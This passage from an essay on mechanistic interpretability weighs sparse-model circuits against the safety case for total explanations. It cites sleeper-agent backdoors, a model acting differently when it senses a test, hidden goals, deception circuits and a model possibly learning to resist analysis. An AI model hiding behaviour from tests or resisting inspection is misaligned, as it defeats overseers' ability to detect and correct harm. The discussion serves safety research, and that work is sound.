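These results are about the search, not sparse training. Drori also replaced the missing activations with zeros, where Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but ones that needed about 100 nodes even for simple pronouns. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing either. In reply to Drori, a developer of parameter decomposition reported similar problems with simple ablations and recommended random or adversarial ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether the 16-fold difference in size holds under such ablations.

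For the same reason, I am cautious about *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a model with a sparse set of neurons. It reports that 14 of 15 circuits recovered at least 95% of the model's behaviour with at most 50 neurons. In one circuit, reversing a neuron associated with hunger made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. This experiment is more convincing than the scores because it tests what a particular neuron does.

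### The price, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from sparsity when the nonzero weights are scattered. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

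Gao accepts having to train a new model because zero weights guarantee that most parts don't interact. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls this requirement a downside, but one worth putting up with because the circuits are so clean.

A complete explanation of the new sparse model may not be true of any dense model, so faithfulness is also a problem. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models make similar errors on individual tokens, about as similar as those of two dense models with different random starting weights. But models can make the same errors through different mechanisms.

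They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Besides the usual training loss, there are three terms:

- a penalty for errors in translation, in both directions
- a penalty if the output differs from the dense model's when a run starts in the dense model and crosses into the sparse one
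- the same penalty for runs that start in the sparse model and cross into the dense one

In these runs, the computation switches between sparse and dense layers only once. A stricter version would test every mixture of the two, but even a model with four attention and four MLP layers has 2⁸ = 256 mixtures.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. They set a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks to its value for a single mark when the text had a double one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", where it doesn't belong.

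This suggests that the bridges can find information the dense model uses, but it doesn't establish that the dense model processes that information in the same steps as the sparse model. A bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its features, so its translation errors are again a remainder. As in Makelov, Lange and Nanda's small example, the change may also work through a route the network doesn't normally use. Stronger evidence would come from testing each step of a whole circuit, such as the one for brackets, in the dense model with interchange interventions.

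## Whether an explanation needs to be total

Nobody has a total explanation of a language model, even a small one. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to fix one kind of mistake may only need to understand a few components. The main argument for explaining everything is about safety:

1. Some harmful behaviours appear only on rare inputs, so ordinary testing can miss them.
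2. The mechanism behind such a behaviour may lie in whatever an explanation leaves out.
3. A partial explanation therefore can't rule the behaviour out.

If this is right, only a total explanation could show that a network has no hidden harmful behaviour.

### Rare inputs and blind spots

Researchers have built models for which the first premise is true. Barez and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" of 2024, models that behave well in standard safety tests but badly when a planted trigger appears. These experiments show that such behaviour can go undetected in testing, but not that ordinary training produces it.

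Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more natural example, because Anthropic found that it behaved differently when its input contained signs of a test. The inputs that testers miss may therefore be common in everyday use. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything harmful.

For the second premise, Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. A deception circuit could still be in the other 70%. They also imagine a team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour. That team would miss a feature that has a harmless-sounding description but still contributes to deception.

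The premise says only that the mechanism *may* lie in the remainder, which is hard to deny. The more useful question is how likely this is. Harmful mechanisms may be harder to find than most, for three reasons. Feature dictionaries do badly on strange inputs, such as the scrambled malware request. Searches that average over many prompts miss components that matter on very few of them. Barez and colleagues also warn that a capable model might learn to resist known methods of analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components.

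On the other hand, most harmful behaviour also needs ordinary abilities. A model that sabotages code has to understand code, so part of the mechanism should run through components that researchers would study anyway. But this helps only if those components do something noticeably different during sabotage.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

One example is enough to show that a network contains a mechanism, but ruling the mechanism out requires a claim about the whole network. Partial explanations are therefore much better suited to detecting a mechanism than to proving its absence.

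Barez and colleagues cite work that detected the sleeper agents' hidden behaviour from their activations, without explaining the rest of the model. In another study they describe, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team could succeed without explaining most of the model.

An unsuccessful search is also evidence, though. Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of containing a certain harmful mechanism, and we search for it with a method that never gives false positives. If we find nothing, that chance falls as follows.

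| Chance that the search would find the mechanism if it existed | Chance that it exists after the search finds nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 81% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The second row relates to a goal that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discussed with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. The episode's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. If a harmful plan used one concept on one occasion, such a tool would catch it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Watching the model for longer could raise this to 90% at most, because the tool never detects the other 10% of concepts.

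A second tool helps only if it finds mechanisms the first one misses. Two independent searches that each miss 30% of mechanisms would together miss 9%, but if both use the same feature dictionary, they could miss the same 30%.

The third premise is therefore right if "rule out" means reducing the probability to zero, but a partial explanation can still reduce it a lot. Even in the strict sense, the premise has an exception. Suppose the explained part of a network favours a safe answer over a harmful one by 5 logits, and we can prove that the rest changes this difference by at most 3. The harmful answer can't win, even though we don't know what the rest does. The safety argument therefore requires us to prove a limit on what the rest can do, but not necessarily to describe it. Compact proofs use this kind of reasoning, but they also showed that such limits can be too loose to be useful.

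A total explanation might not be enough for safety either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the field explains models, while people use systems that may combine a model with tools, repeated calls or other models. A group of AI agents may behave in ways that are hard to predict from an explanation of each one. People would also have to recognise a harmful mechanism from its description, which is difficult in a very long explanation.

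### The case for partial tools

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a proxy task, a problem measurable on today's models that should teach researchers something about making future ones safe. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if these fail.

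The team's reasons are partly practical. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses how Anthropic dealt with Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector, a direction that they could add to the model's activations, and used it to suppress this awareness and see how the model behaved without it. Nanda argues that this simple technique was more effective than complex ones. It also left the mechanism behind the awareness largely unexplained.

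The other reason is that complete understanding may not be achievable. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He finds it unrealistic to expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. In a related argument in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that anyone could compress a very large model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

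If they are right, it makes little sense to judge safety by whether a total explanation exists. Every model would fail this test, so we couldn't use it to decide which of two models is safer or what to fix first. Pursuing total explanations also takes money and people that could go into monitoring, safety training or better tests. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and even then the result leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. Waiting for complete understanding before releasing a model would also delay its benefits and the lessons from real use.

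This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't refute the safety argument. It is about how best to reduce the risk of hidden behaviour, given that we can't rule it out. Whether reducing the risk is enough depends on the harm. A 2% chance that a model would help cause a catastrophe is unacceptable, even though the same chance of an undiscovered problem with brackets would be fine.

Partial tools also have problems. According to Barez and colleagues, steering vectors derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and nothing alerts the user when they stop working. A tool that does well on a proxy task may still fail on the rare inputs that matter most.

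### The ambitious side's answer

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argued for ambitious interpretability in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise this position, partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, so researchers need a theory of a model's internal algorithms complete enough to rule out hidden failures and deception. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this. He proposes measuring progress with fairly loose tests of features and circuits at first, then stricter ones as methods improve.

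Both sides therefore want measurable progress, but they measure different things. A pragmatic researcher might test whether a method detects deception better than a simple prompt does, while an ambitious one would check whether a circuit still passes a harder version of the test.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the first kind of measurement crowds out understanding. Interpretability methods require extra work but have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so researchers keep the ones that compete well, whether or not they explain anything. The post's example is tools that describe activations in words. Their descriptions can include thoughts the model didn't have, and researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description.

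A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have known what their theories would change. This is true, but we remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and many other people who followed their curiosity found nothing important. The DeepMind post also allows curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers set a time limit and test their findings on a proxy task.

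An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could plant harmful behaviours with rare triggers in a set of models, then give two teams the same budget to find them, one using quick tools and the other building fuller explanations. This would only compare how well the two approaches detect such behaviours, and planted ones may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic methods for immediate safety work and ambitious ones for the long-term goal of guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. Except in high-stakes uses, they would let developers release a model without full transparency once it meets well-defined practical standards. They want interpretability to be one of several layers of protection.

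Their advice about guarantees doesn't fit well with their conclusion that even extensive reverse-engineering can leave several explanations consistent with all the evidence, as happened with the networks that learned group operations. If several explanations remain, ambitious research may also fail to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, unless every one of them rules it out.

Their most practical recommendation is to replace claims like "no deception circuit exists" with something like "we found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores". Readers can then see how much remains unexamined.

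### Gaps and abstractions

Philosophers of science have long debated how much an explanation may leave out. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a strict standard, associated with the philosopher Carl Craver, that a mechanistic explanation should specify every part and operation that makes a causal difference, with no gaps or placeholders. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver call an account that deliberately omits some structural details a "mechanism sketch".

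Rabiza argues that sketches are good enough for most work on AI. The omitted details he has in mind are mostly about the physical computer. We rarely need to know how a chip stores a number to understand why a network misclassified a photograph, although the hardware can matter, for example if it is too slow for a self-driving car. He also cites the view that abstract explanations apply to more cases and are easier to follow. A developer looking for a bug may need details that would confuse an ordinary user.

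Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, are more worried about omissions. Many studies find a component that affects a behaviour but don't identify the operation it performs. Citing Craver, they warn that such incomplete mechanisms can create a false sense of understanding. For example, one study found that even when a fact is located in certain layers of a language model, editing those layers may not be an effective way to change it.

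Neuroscientists had a similar experience with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood the parts better only after proposing the steps of the computation.

However, Vilas and colleagues also say that an explanation can be complete at one level while ignoring details at another. The two views are compatible if we distinguish abstractions from gaps. In the three-digit example, the algorithm "add x and y, then add z" leaves out how the network adds two digits. This is an abstraction, because the algorithm still predicts the result of every swap. The account of indirect object identification doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. This is a gap, because the behaviour depends on where they attend, and the account can't predict that.

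A total explanation can therefore contain abstractions but not gaps. Abstractions can make an explanation apply more widely. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some circuit-level algorithms stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although different components carry them out. An explanation that listed the exact components would have to change whenever the components did.

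More detail doesn't guarantee more understanding. Some neuroscientists hoped that mapping all of the brain's connections would explain how it thinks. Vilas and colleagues cite the assessment that these mapping projects "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one function.

In safety work, it can be hard to tell whether an omission is a harmless abstraction or a gap in the explanation. A detail that makes no difference on any tested input looks harmless to omit, but omitting it leaves a gap if it matters on one untested input in a million.

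### When a better score means leaving something out

Simplicity can also conflict with totality. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new data) and unification (explaining many observations together). They rate compact proofs highly on many of these virtues. Circuit explanations do poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain each circuit separately.

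Totality is not on the list, though their definition of a mechanistic explanation partly implies it by requiring a continuous chain of causes without unexplained gaps. But this requirement applies to the phenomenon under study, and the definition doesn't require that phenomenon to include everything the network does.

Another virtue on the list is being hard to vary. A bad explanation can survive contrary evidence by adding a special exception each time, as astronomers once did by adding extra circles to the orbits of the planets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the score

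hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation E assigns to the observations. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

Suppose a network does something harmful on one input in a million. A simple explanation that leaves this out might give the harmful output a probability of about one in a million, and so lose 20 bits of accuracy each time the output occurs. Describing the mechanism adds 100 bits to the explanation. In a million observations, we would expect to see the behaviour once, so including the mechanism would gain only about 20 bits of accuracy, and the simpler explanation scores better. With ten million observations, the gain rises to about 200 bits, and the fuller explanation scores better.

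On a small dataset, the score therefore favours leaving out the kind of mechanism the safety argument is about. This is reasonable if the goal is to avoid inventing mechanisms to fit noise, but not if missing a real one could be disastrous. We could give harmful outcomes more weight, but then the score would reflect how much we care about an error as well as how likely an explanation is to be true.

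In their paper on the philosophy of the field, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that goals matter in this way. A rough explanation may be enough to steer or monitor a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a precise one. They quote a common saying that we can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. The same network could therefore have a total explanation for one purpose and only a partial one for another.

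### Whether people could understand everything

The argument so far has assumed that someone could understand a total explanation if they had one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the idea that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise (use patterns in their training data to handle new inputs).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from two sets of concepts, those the machine uses and those people understand. Some machine concepts are unfamiliar, but people could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", might be impossible to translate into human terms. If many important parts of a model's behaviour depend on alien concepts, the project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed.

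In the strong version of the principle, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", while in the weak version they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the complexity class and give no arguments for either version. They present the principle as a conjecture and ask others to make it precise and to prove or refute it.

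They do give an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other of the same class. The analogy has a weakness, because simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in GPT-2 small by hand and get the right next word without knowing why.

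The principle is a structural hypothesis, because most methods would not reveal it if the principle were false. If a model used alien concepts, researchers might give misleading labels to some of a sparse autoencoder's features, and the rest of the alien computation could end up in the reconstruction error.

The hypothesis assumes less about the form of mechanisms than most methods do, since it doesn't say that they are sparse, linear or modular. But the strong version makes a claim about every important mechanism in a whole class of minds, including minds that nobody has built yet. It would also be hard to refute without better definitions. If a mechanism resisted all attempts to understand it, a defender could say that it wasn't important, that the network belonged to another class, or that people needed more time.

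The evidence doesn't settle the question. Researchers now understand how some small networks add numbers or compose permutations, so learned algorithms can be understandable. ARC failed to explain most of a 432-parameter network, which shows that even tiny networks can be hard to understand, but not that understanding them is impossible.

The weak version isn't enough for the safety argument. If people could understand a model's behaviour on all but one input in a million, they would understand "most" of its behaviour, but the harmful mechanism could still be in the part they couldn't understand. The principle is also about networks that generalise, whereas a total explanation has to include whatever a network has merely memorised. That could include a planted trigger, although the trigger might be easy to understand once someone finds it.

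### What would remain if the principle is false

If some important concepts are alien, an explanation of behaviour that depends on them can't be both total and legible. We could then give up legibility, as ARC does by requiring only that an algorithm be able to use its explanations. But people would have to trust the algorithm without being able to check its reasoning. Someone would also have to define harm precisely enough for the algorithm to estimate how often it occurs, so the approach would work best for dangers people have already thought of.

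Another possibility is to keep explanations legible but explain less of the model. A concept that a model uses to plan chess moves may have no role when the model closes a bracket, so people might fully understand how it closes brackets without understanding how it plans chess moves. They could also understand what an alien concept affects without understanding the concept itself. If researchers can prove that a group of neurons influences only chess moves, they can rule out harm from it elsewhere without translating it.

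Developers could also try to build networks that use only concepts people can understand. The principle would then be a design requirement, and researchers could test how well each network meets it. Weight-sparse training is a step in this direction, but it only restricts the number of connections, so a network could still combine them in ways that make no sense to us.
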